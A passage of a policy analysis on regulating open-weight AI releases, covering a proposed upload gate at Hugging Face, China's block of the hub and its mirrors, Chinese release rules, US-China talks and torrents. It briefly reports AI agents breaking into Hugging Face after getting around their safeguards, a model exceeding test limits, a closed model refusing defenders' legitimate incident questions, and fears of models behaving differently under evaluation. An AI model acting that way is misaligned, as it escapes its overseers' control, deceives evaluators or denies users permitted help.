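Identity checks are weakest against the most dangerous uploaders. Criminals can use stolen documents, invent a person or pay somebody else to pass the check, leaving investigators with the name of a victim or a stand-in. An intelligence service can issue genuine documents in a false name. Anyone unwilling to fake an identity could release the model through a torrent or a foreign hub instead.

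A narrower rule would be less burdensome. A hub or an outside verifier could check uploaders' identities privately, let them publish under pseudonyms, and reveal their names only under a court order. The rule could apply only to large models that don't match a published one, which would spare most hobbyists. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs counted hold models with three to eight billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. But Miqu might have escaped this rule, because a hub that compared its weights with published models would probably have classed it as another derivative of Llama 2 unless somebody noticed how much better it was.

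## Hugging Face as an enforcement point

Kimi K3, copies of LLaMA and Miqu all ended up on Hugging Face, and American law can compel the company that runs it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of how such sites police uploads, describes Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. A government could order the company to keep a model off the site until somebody has tested it. The company would have to apply that order to thousands of uploads a day, and nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at its file.

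### The company and its files

Hugging Face runs a free site where people share models and datasets, and it rents out machines on which customers can run models from the site. Hugging Face, Inc. is a Delaware corporation with offices in New York and Paris, so American and French authorities can both reach its staff and money. Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for about $12.9 billion (Cirrone, *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, 2026). *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (Tech.eu, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely completion date.

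Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in about seven months, a net increase of roughly 2,500 a day. Daily uploads are higher because people also delete models.

The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of these models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads, but this share understates their reach because an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

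### What the site already screens and removes

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, meaning code hidden in a model file that runs when somebody opens it. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on the site, according to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*. Such scans do not measure what a model can do, and they leave gaps. In July 2025 another firm, Pillar Security, disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions inside a common type of model file, and Hugging Face declined to class it as a security issue.

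The site also lets uploaders require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. For Llama 2, Hugging Face admitted only people on a list that Meta supplied. Gorwa and Veale point out that the site does not check the contact details, and call the arrangement "friction theatre" unless somebody does. Hugging Face itself can disable the demo on a model's page or the button that deploys the model to a cloud service. This deters casual users, but anyone who can still download the model can run it elsewhere.

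Hugging Face's content rules were minimal until 2022 and have grown since. A version from June 2023 restricts malicious code, sexual content that uses people without their consent, and material that promotes weapons development. Staff also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people have used it. The policy depends mainly on purpose and use. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen would not obviously break it if the company that published the model had no such intention, and neither would a model without safeguards. Two of the trending models in late October had "uncensored" in their names and were listed with about two million downloads each.

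Removals on request used to be rare. By November 2023, Hugging Face's public record listed ten takedown requests. One led to the removal of a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited a clause in the underlying software's licence that forbade political use. Hugging Face later said the request came from the rightsholder, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had pressed for it. GitHub had received similar requests from Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently did not remove the projects worldwide. A hub with a working system for refusing models would get more such requests, from many governments.

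### Three disputed models

In the summer of 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the easy ways to try it. But staff then blocked access entirely because they could find no way to limit its use to research.

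This was an easy case because the uploader had announced what the model was for, but senior people still argued about it for days. A test certificate might not have settled the argument, since the model, as Kilcher pointed out, scored better than its parent on a benchmark of truthful answers. People who had downloaded the model before the block also posted copies elsewhere.

The dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, was about who had the right to publish it. Researchers at the start-up Runway and a Munich university had developed the underlying method, and Stability AI had paid for the computing. Stability was holding version 1.5 back while it considered how people might misuse it. On October 20, 2022, Runway published the model on Hugging Face. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove it, calling the release a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face marked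 the page as disputed and left the files up while it waited for a formal legal request. Runway replied that it was entitled to release the model, and Stability soon withdrew its request.

Hugging Face turned out to be right to wait, but if the model had been stolen, the same delay would have given people time to copy it. Hugging Face had no way to tell whether the uploader was a joint developer or a thief. By August 2023 the model was among the ten most downloaded on the site. When Runway deleted its page a year later, other accounts soon reposted the model, so even its publisher could not withdraw it.

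The third case began on Civitai, a site for image models, which banned models that depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, whose rules already restricted sexual content made without the subject's consent. Gorwa and Veale had found an early sign of this in 2023, when Civitai tightened an earlier rule and a user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model in their collection in case the models disappeared.

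These files are mostly small add-ons that adjust a larger image model, so a testing requirement that applied only to large models would not cover them. Screening by description would also miss some, since Gorwa and Veale report that some uploaders on Civitai hid a model's purpose behind coded labels. A model can also remain on a site that has banned it. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found several there in autumn 2023.

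### An upload gate

All three decisions came after publication, when copies already existed. A testing rule for hubs would have to apply before publication, and it could have five steps.

1. The hub's software reads the number of parameters from each new file. Anything above a threshold, say 100 billion, needs a test certificate. The count should cover parameters and not gigabytes, because compression shrinks files so well. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) describes a method that uses 1.125 bits per weight, which lets a 27-billion-parameter model fit where an 8-billion one used to. An add-on should count as being as large as the model it alters. Capability would be a better criterion than size, but the hub would have to test every model to apply it. Size can decide which models need a test, and a regulator can add smaller ones by name.

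2. The uploader attaches a certificate that an approved evaluator has signed. It contains the hash of the tested weights, the tests and their results, and confirmation that the evaluators also tested the model with its refusals removed. The hub checks the signature and the hash, which takes seconds. Derivatives have different hashes, so they need another route. If a provenance test links one to a certified parent, the parent's certificate covers it, unless the uploader has trained it much further. This is reasonable because the evaluators have already tried the cheap alterations that most hobbyists make.

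3. The model stays private until the checks are complete. Most uploads would clear in minutes. A case that needs a person should have a deadline, such as five working days. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required advance review to be quick and put the burden of going to court on the censor, and a gate ordered by law would face the same argument if courts treat weights as speech. The hub should not store full weights during the hold. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes how the agents got around their safeguards first, so a collection of untested, unreleased models on one company's servers would be a poor idea. A hash and a small sample of the weights are enough for the checks.

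4. The software compares every upload, whatever its size, with a list of refused models. The list would cover models that failed their tests and models that somebody leaked. A regulator would keep it, in the form of fingerprints. Exact copies match by hash, and altered ones need the provenance tests.

5. A reviewer looks at each match before the hub refuses anything, gives the uploader reasons, and offers an appeal to an outside body. GitHub's experience is useful here. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a tool for downloading videos, after a copyright complaint from the music industry. It restored the tool the next month on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such claims. The appeal should also be open to people who use pseudonyms. An American copyright counter-notice requires a name, and some people with a good case would rather give up than supply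 one.

The gate has to run on every change to a model's files as well as on new pages. Otherwise an uploader could pass with a harmless model and then swap the weights. It also has to run when somebody makes a private page public or shares it widely.

### How much work the gate would create

If Hugging Face receives 2,500 uploads a day and 1% of them exceed 100 billion parameters, it receives 25 such models a day. The 1% is an assumption, as there seems to be no published figure. This estimate also assumes that 24 of the 25 are derivatives and one is new. One new large model a day is probably an overestimate, since the release report lists only 15 notable releases of any size in 29 days. If the provenance test recognises a derivative's parent 90% of the time, it clears about 22 of the 24, leaving reviewers two or three derivatives and the new model each day.

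The refused list produces more work because the software checks every upload against it. Suppose five uploads a day are copies of refused models, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of other uploads. It would then flag 4.5 copies and about 25 other uploads a day, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

The table shows how the load changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming two hours of review per case and a 37.5-hour work week. The load includes the three or four daily cases from the size threshold.

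| False-alarm rate | Innocent uploads flagged per day | Refused models flagged per day | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 64% | 4 |
| 1% | 25 | 4.5 | 15% | 12 |
| 5% | 125 | 4.5 | 3% | 50 |

Hugging Face could afford twelve reviewers. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million a year. Hugging Face would need more than 900 reviewers if people had to review every upload. Matching takes little compute. At the speed of Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, four machines running all day could handle 2,500 models with seven billion parameters each.

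The error rates are the weak part of this calculation. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches among 107 mismatched pairs, but that result is compatible with an actual error rate of nearly 3%. The share of uploads wrongly flagged also grows with the number of refused models. If a test errs once in 1,000 comparisons and compares each upload with 50 refused models, it would wrongly flag about 5% of uploads, assuming independent errors. The 50 reviewers would then spend nearly all their time on innocent hobbyists, and in practice they would start approving cases without reading them.

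Missed models matter more for safety. At a 90% catch rate, one refused model gets through every two days, and people can copy it before anyone notices. Someone who submits a model ten times, disguised differently each time, would have about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once, if the attempts are independent. The hub would have to limit repeated attempts, which is hard without identity checks.

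### Which of the hard releases it would stop

The gate would work best on foreign developers that want to use Hugging Face. Kimi K3 has 28 times the threshold number of parameters, so Moonshot would have had to get a certificate or publish elsewhere. The site's 13 million users are a good reason to get the certificate. An evaluator outside the US government would help, since a Chinese company may not want to send unreleased weights to CAISI. If Moonshot refused, it could post K3 on ModelScope, and Americans could legally download it there unless another rule prohibited it.

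Anonymous uploaders would face the same check, because it examines the file and does not require the uploader's identity. A 200-billion-parameter model from an unknown account would stay private until somebody produced a certificate. Miqu would have been below the threshold, and even a lower threshold would not have caught it if the provenance test had linked it to Llama 2.

Leaked models are the hardest to block. LLaMA first appeared as a torrent, which no check at a hub would have caught. The refused list could have kept the converted copy off Hugging Face, where it stayed for months, but only after Meta had reported the leak and a regulator had added the model to the list. Developers could speed this up by registering fingerprints of their most capable models before release, without giving the weights to anyone. A stolen model would then match a fingerprint the first time someone uploaded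 it to a hub.

### What the law asks of hosts

American law leaves hosts mostly free to decide what they host. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects websites from most liability for what their users post and for removing content in good faith. Gorwa and Veale call this immunity a global anomaly. It probably covers a model file uploaded by a user, but probably not the outputs a hub generates by running the model itself. The immunity does not extend to federal crimes or intellectual property, and a state law that made hubs liable for untested models would probably conflict with it. Congress could make an exception, and has started to regulate hosts in other areas. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent.

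Hosts are most familiar with copyright takedowns, but only a rightsholder can use them. Meta could send notices about LLaMA, but a regulator has no rights in a Chinese model, and the developer that holds those rights wants the model online. The uploader can also send a counter-notice, after which the host must normally restore the file within 10 to 14 working days unless the claimant sues.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. A host loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. The knowledge must be specific, and the illegality must be clear to a careful business without a detailed investigation. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint would meet this standard if the host needed scientific analysis to verify it, as it would for a claim that a model can help design a weapon. They propose standard evidence packs that would set out what a complainant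 must show for each kind of harm.

Hugging Face is probably too small for the heaviest duties in the Digital Services Act, which begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it must still explain its removals to uploaders. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), however, the Court of Justice allowed orders to find and remove copies of particular unlawful content. An order to block named models therefore has a better chance in court than an order to look for dangerous ones.

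The EU's AI Act has no category designed for hubs. Gorwa and Veale think a hub might count as a distributor, but that reading would clash with the protection for hosts. They note that market-surveillance authorities can already order takedowns.

A new law would have to make it illegal to host a model on the refused list, and specify who adds models to the list and what evidence they need. Publishing the list would give every host specific knowledge of which models are banned, which solves the European problem. In the United States, Congress would have to write the duty into federal law and override Section 230 where it conflicts. The law should protect a hub that follows the required steps but misses a disguised model, or the hub will refuse anything doubtful. It should also cover every site that distributes weights, including GitHub and Google's Kaggle.

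Fedasiuk suggests a faster route that would need no new statute. The Commerce Department could use Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order on foreign technology in American supply chains, to make hubs document where models come from and scan them for signs of tampering. The order is aimed at technology from foreign adversaries, so it would suit Chinese releases but probably would not cover a leaked French model like Miqu.

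### Whether a refusal would make a difference

MacCarthy's case for banning dangerous open models depends on American law reaching hubs and large cloud companies. MacCarthy is answering the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights are "shared globally in minutes" once published. MacCarthy expects a ban to push such models into the same places as stolen credit cards and illegal weapons, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

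Peng's estimate of "minutes" is right for small models but too short for the largest. The smallest quantised LLaMA, at four gigabytes, takes about half a minute to download on a gigabit connection. A four-bit copy of K3 takes around three hours on the same connection and more than a day on a typical home line. Removing a large model quickly would therefore reduce the number of copies, but it would not stop a laboratory or a criminal group with a good connection from downloading one.

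MacCarthy goes too far in saying that people would have to use a major platform. Fedasiuk counts dozens of mirrors and third-party sites that offer DeepSeek and Qwen models, and concludes that a ban would be unenforceable. Fedasiuk still wants minimum safety standards for models distributed through American infrastructure, arguing that Google or Amazon should not host a hacking tool just because criminals can find it elsewhere. The two recommend fairly similar rules but disagree about how much those rules would achieve.

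The concentration of downloads supports MacCarthy on ordinary users. Most people download a few popular models from one site, and few would search for a mirror to get one that a regulator had refused. A gate would probably keep a refused model out of most American products. Peng's objection is much stronger for determined attackers, who need only one copy. Fedasiuk adds that strict rules could push developers towards Chinese hubs that do no screening, which would also weaken the gate for ordinary users.

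Hugging Face has argued for open models and against treating Chinese ones as a special danger. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports Delangue's complaint that American laboratories are building in silos while China wins the race in open models. The company's best evidence is its own investigation of the July intrusion. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that a closed American model treated the staff's questions about the attack as hacking and refused to help, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, on their own machines. The skill that would worry an evaluator had helped defenders, and the refused list would need to account for that.

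In the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed an open letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. The letter asked for continued access to open models that are already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". Just Security reads that phrase as allowing safety tests, and proposes that every model, Chinese or American, should have to pass one to enter the American market. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open models, but supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones. The letter's wording would allow a platform to hold back new releases, but not to remove models people already use.

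Nvidia's purchase will change who makes these decisions. Stanciuc reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised to keep the site open to all models, frameworks, clouds and computing platforms. But Nvidia depends on the Commerce Department for export licences, so it may find it hard to refuse an informal request to block a model. It also competes with some of the uploaders. Nvidia and its rival AMD each published more than 200 open models in the first part of 2026, more than anyone else, and if Nvidia alone ran the gate, it would decide when AMD's models appeared.

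## China: a blocked hub, its substitutes, and control over Chinese releases

China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, probably to control what people in China could see and use rather than to stop dangerous models. The block is still the best evidence of what happens when a government cuts off access to the largest model hub. China is also the only state that can order Moonshot or Zhipu to test a model before publishing it.

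### How access ended

In May 2023, Chinese users began reporting trouble reaching Hugging Face. Chiu (2024), in the news site Rest of World, dated the first block to May 7 using data from GFWeb, a platform that constantly checks millions of websites from inside and outside China. Access soon returned, according to L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. By September 12 the site was unreachable again without a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country.

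Hugging Face confirmed the problem only in October. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now."

Chinese authorities do not seem to have given a reason for blocking the site. The usual explanation is that it let the public try models that ignored China's content rules for generative AI. Those rules took effect on August 15, 2023, before the September block but after the one in May, although regulators had published a draft in April. One article requires the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. L-Squared suggests that officials also wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms. The content explanation is better supported,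 because Chiu found that most of the AI sites China blocked were tools for generating text, images or video.

China has treated the code-hosting site GitHub more gently than Hugging Face, blocking it from time to time but never for good, probably because Chinese programmers could not do their jobs without it. Some users felt they needed Hugging Face just as much. One Beijing engineer spent almost four weeks phoning and emailing government offices to try to get Hugging Face restored, and each office passed the problem to another.

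Researchers at companies and universities usually have a legal way around the block through a VPN, but hobbyists and beginners often do not. In one well-known case, a programmer lost three years' salary for using a VPN. The restrictions may also have grown since. Users in a forum thread titled *Hf.space has been blocked in China* report that the separate address for Hugging Face's demos has stopped working too, though none of them had measured this systematically.

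### Mirrors

Developers who could not open Hugging Face got the same files from other addresses. The best known is HF-Mirror, a donation-funded mirror of huggingface.co for developers in China. Users change one setting, and Hugging Face's own download tool then fetches the files from the mirror. Some Chinese software has the option built in. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a help page for the language-processing library MindNLP, explains how to choose among several mirrors and other repositories.

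Larger platforms also keep copies. GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, has an area called hf_mirrors that holds models as large as *Ling-2.6-1T*, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

The authorities could have acted against these sites. They did punish people who resold access to ChatGPT (Feng, *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, 2024). This suggests that officials care mostly about chatbots that ordinary people can use, and much less about engineers downloading weights. So the Chinese case shows what a half-hearted block achieves, and a government determined to keep weights out might do better.

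### ModelScope and Gitee

The main domestic substitute is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started in November 2022. It was small when the block began, with a little over 1,000 models at the end of July 2023, compared with several hundred thousand on Hugging Face.

*Models Are Codes* (2024), a security study, counted 5,749 models on ModelScope and 752,269 on Hugging Face in July 2024, so ModelScope had less than 1% as many. According to Alibaba Cloud figures reported in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026), ModelScope grew from 70,000 models at the end of June 2025 to 170,000 nine months later, and from 16 million users to 25 million. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found about 2.56 million models on Hugging Face that year, so ModelScope by then had nearly 7%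 as many.

That percentage does not measure how much of Hugging Face's catalogue is also on ModelScope, because some models on ModelScope are not on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published an overlap figure. The AI Wire found that 1.5% of Hugging Face's models account for 99.2% of downloads, which implies that only about 40,000 models matter to most users, and ModelScope is large enough to include all of them. Without a proper comparison this is uncertain, but ModelScope probably has most of the popular models and lacks the long tail of rarely downloaded ones.

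ModelScope also hosts foreign developers' models. Its bulletins from the summer of 2025 list Google's Gemma 3n, the German image model FLUX.1 Kontext, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Mistral's Devstral and Hugging Face's own SmolLM3 among the new arrivals. ModelScope's initiator, Zhou Jingren, told Li in *魔搭社区2周年* that authors upload all models themselves and that the platform does not interfere. Zhou said this was why rivals such as ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent publish on a site that Alibaba started. In 2023, L-Squared had expected companies to avoid a competitor's hub.

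Gitee, China's main domestic alternative to GitHub, was less useful for AI than Hugging Face at the time of the block. It had more than 10 million users at the end of 2022, but a search there for "Llama" in October 2023 returned about 200 results, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face.

### Whether the block held Chinese developers back

Many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Meta's Llama, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe, and by *The ATOM Report*'s count Chinese models have led in downloads since the summer of 2025. Many people had instead expected the block on the hub to hold China back. One commenter on the question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote that China would "inevitably be behind" in AI, and the technology investor Xu argued that the block would help keep the country behind the United States in generative AI.

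Chinese laboratories also kept publishing on Hugging Face after their government blocked it. Between August 2024 and August 2025 they accounted for 17.1% of the site's downloads, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, DeepSeek had more followers on the site than any other organisation in early 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen team was fourth.

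The block clearly failed to cut professional developers off from foreign weights, but it may still have done harm. Chinese AI might have advanced faster without it, and the people it hurt most, beginners without a VPN, are the least visible in these figures.

### If a Western rule removed a Chinese model

If an American or European rule forced Hugging Face to delete a Chinese model, the obvious places to look for it would be the substitutes that developed behind China's block of the site, but not all of them would still have it.

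| Site | What it holds | After a removal from Hugging Face | Foreign pressure point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | About 170,000 models, which their makers upload | Still available if the developer had also posted it there | Alibaba's business in America and Europe |
| GitCode | Copies of models in its hf_mirrors area | Probably still available | None obvious |
| Gitee | Mostly code, with few AI models in 2023 | Only if somebody had uploaded it | None obvious |
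| HF-Mirror | Whatever is on Hugging Face | Probably gone, unless the mirror had kept its own copy | None obvious |

ModelScope is the most important of these. ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), lists DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot among the more than 1,000 institutions that publish there. Moonshot put Kimi K2 on the site in 2025. Alibaba Cloud has launched an English-language version, so an American user does not need to read Chinese.

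Alibaba could be a chokepoint. It has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in the United States and Europe, so American or European officials could threaten its listing or cloud sales if ModelScope went on serving a refused model to their citizens. Alibaba could respond by blocking foreign visitors from the model's page. Deleting the model for everyone would be much harder, particularly if Beijing objected.

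Stopping domestic users would take more than that. A government could order internet providers to block the sites, as courts in several countries already do with piracy sites, but users can get around such a block in seconds with a VPN. China regulates VPNs and runs the world's most elaborate internet filter, but its developers still got their models. In the United States, VPNs are legal and common, and a developer could switch to another source by changing a line of code.

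A block, like a gate at Hugging Face, would mainly affect people who do not look for a way around it. This is roughly what happened in China, where the burden fell on novices.

### What China requires before a release

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public there are exempt.

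Any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means any popular chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. Under a technical standard from February 2024, testers must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. Unacceptable answers are mostly those that Chinese law already forbids, such as calls for subversion or separatism, along with discrimination and infringements of other people's rights. The tests do not measure dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

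Publishing weights does not by itself trigger the Measures, because a downloadable file is not a service that answers questions, and people in mainland China cannot normally open Hugging Face. In practice, most leading Chinese models do go through some form of assessment, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba also run chatbots in China. But the assessment covers the chatbot, including any filters around it, and the Measures do not require a company to complete it before posting the weights abroad.

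The rules constrain businesses that build on a model. Draft requirements from October 2023 barred providers of services to the public from using a foundation model that had not completed filing, and L-Squared noted that this would rule out nearly everything on Hugging Face. China therefore controls domestic use quite tightly and leaves publication mostly alone. A Western government could treat Chinese models in much the same way.

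### The talks about limiting overseas access

In the summer of 2026 Beijing considered going further by limiting overseas access to leading Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July 8 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with a month of meetings between officials and technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees exports, led the meetings, and the state planning agency attended.

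Officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, closed and open, including ones not yet released. They also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as a national-security offence, which would be much harsher than the American reporting rules that applied to a leak like LLaMA's. The scope was undecided, the limits might have covered only future models, and the sources did not know whether they would take effect.

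That May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had sketched a possible system, according to a summary published by a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only inside China. Of any country's proposals, this one would come closest to a working testing mandate for Chinese open-weight models, because it would bind the laboratories before they published and Chinese officials could enforce it.

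Neither idea has had any visible result. Moonshot published K3's weights less than three weeks after the Reuters report, and Fortune (2026) described Americans adopting it the same day. Zhipu had attended the discussions, and in September it published the model that CAISI rated the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. In November the House Homeland Security Committee still wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restrictions.

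The most likely reason is that open releases serve China well. The committee cites an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a ban on overseas access would undo much of that influence. Officials may still change their minds if they decide a Chinese model is more useful kept secret than released abroad. Withholding the model would keep its weights from criminals and from American companies that use Chinese models to cut costs, but nobody outside China would learn from this what the model could do.

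### The September talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in the week before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language.

Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave little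 detail.

As reported, the agreement does not commit either government to test a model or to hold one back, and neither seems to have published any results from the November round. The incident channel could still be useful, but only after a release. If an attacker used a Chinese model against American banks, as someone did in South Korea, officials would have somebody to call, and the Chinese developer might know something about how its model behaves. The same would apply if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese system.

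### Market access as leverage

MacCarthy thinks the United States could give Beijing a reason to agree on testing by making its safety tests a condition of market access. Exempting open models from review, in MacCarthy's view, gives up that incentive and gets nothing in return. MacCarthy expects cooperation to last where the common interest is clear, narrow and technical, even while the two countries' dispute over chips continues.

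The threat of exclusion gives Washington more leverage over Chinese companies than over the Chinese state. Exclusion would put Moonshot's subscriptions and Alibaba's cloud sales at risk. The House committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so exclusion would cost Chinese developers more now than it would have a year or two ago. The companies would presumably lobby Beijing for a deal, but a government that sees open models as a source of influence might prefer to blame Washington for shutting them out.

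Beijing could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did when Washington raised tariffs in 2025. The two sides were still discussing those shipments at the September summit. China could not retaliate in kind, because OpenAI already refuses to serve mainland China and the leading American chatbots have hardly any sales there to lose. An administration would have to decide whether a testing agreement was worth the risk to rare earth supplies. The condition would be easier to defend if it also applied to American open models, such as the one Meta plans to publish. A rule that covered only Chinese models would look protectionist, and some of its supporters would intend it to be.

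### Would either side trust the other's tests?

The main objection to any such agreement is that neither country would believe the other's results. *GT investigates* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a research team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that calls American "security tests" and "risk reports" on Chinese models "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect". One of the article's examples is the American firm Frontier Security's finding that K3 had got past its test limits.

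The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying this, but it does cite evidence of the motive. It quotes a July post in which OpenAI's Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, recommended directing every agency to issue guidance that creates fear, uncertainty and doubt about Chinese models. When influential Americans have proposed using regulation this way, a Chinese laboratory has good reason to wonder whether a failed American test reflects a real problem with its model.

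The distrust is mutual. The House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. An American official who believes this would not accept a Chinese testing centre's certificate.

Chinese test results are easier to verify for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can repeat the tests once the weights are public. A Chinese laboratory could test its model before release and send both governments the results with a hash of the weights. After publication, CAISI would check that the hash matched the released file and repeat the tests. A laboratory that reported false results would be caught within days, and Washington would trust its next report less. The check would come too late to prevent that model's release, but it would give the laboratory a reason to report honestly on the next one.

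Lying about test results is also easier to detect than lack of effort. If a laboratory reports that its model solved 20% of 200 hacking tasks and CAISI gets 45%, the gap is more than five standard errors, too large to be luck. But CAISI may have given the model better tools and more attempts, and a laboratory that wants a low score can test lazily without falsifying anything. An agreement would therefore have to specify the test method in detail, including the removal of refusals and some further training.

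Secrecy makes that difficult. The benchmarks that the NSA uses under the June executive order are classified, and neither country will give a rival its best test of offensive hacking. Hacking skill is also an asset to both governments. Reuters reports that Chinese officials are deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against them, which would naturally lead them to want a Chinese equivalent rather than a limit on both.

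Pathogens are a more promising place to start. Neither government gains from a public model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, since an outbreak would not stay in the country where it began. The two could agree on how to run the tests without exchanging the most sensitive test questions, and each could test its own AI laboratories' models. Beijing would still have to be willing to block the release of a model that failed, which current Chinese rules do not provide for.

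## Torrents and the record of anti-piracy enforcement

Every mirror and Chinese hub has an operator, but a torrent does not need a site that somebody runs, so Meta's takedown notices could not remove the LLaMA torrent. Copyright owners have fought torrents and earlier file-sharing tools since the late 1990s, and economists have measured some of the results. The copyright owners' record is probably the best evidence of how well a government could suppress a model that had failed its tests.

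### How a torrent works

BitTorrent is the most common system for peer-to-peer sharing, in which people copy files from one another. It splits a file into pieces, usually no larger than a few megabytes, and computes a hash of each piece. The torrent's description consists of these hashes and the file's name and size. A hash of that description identifies the torrent.

A magnet link is a line of text that contains this identifying hash. The link for Mistral's first public model, reproduced on Hugging Face's *mistral-7B-v0.1* page, consists of a 40-character hash, a name and the addresses of two trackers. Trackers are servers that list the computers, called peers, currently sharing a torrent. They hold no part of the file.

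When someone opens a magnet link, the download goes through four steps.

1. The software asks the trackers for peers. If the trackers are down, it can ask other users' computers, which keep a shared directory.
2. It gets the torrent's description from a peer and checks it against the hash in the link.
3. It downloads different pieces from many peers at once and checks each piece against its own hash, so nobody can slip in an altered one.
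4. It starts offering pieces to other people as soon as it has them.

A person who has the whole file and stays connected is a seeder. Authorities can shut down a tracker or a website that lists magnet links, but the file stays on the seeders' machines, often in private homes. People sharing a torrent can see one another's internet addresses, and copyright owners have used those addresses to sue downloaders, though a VPN hides a user's address.

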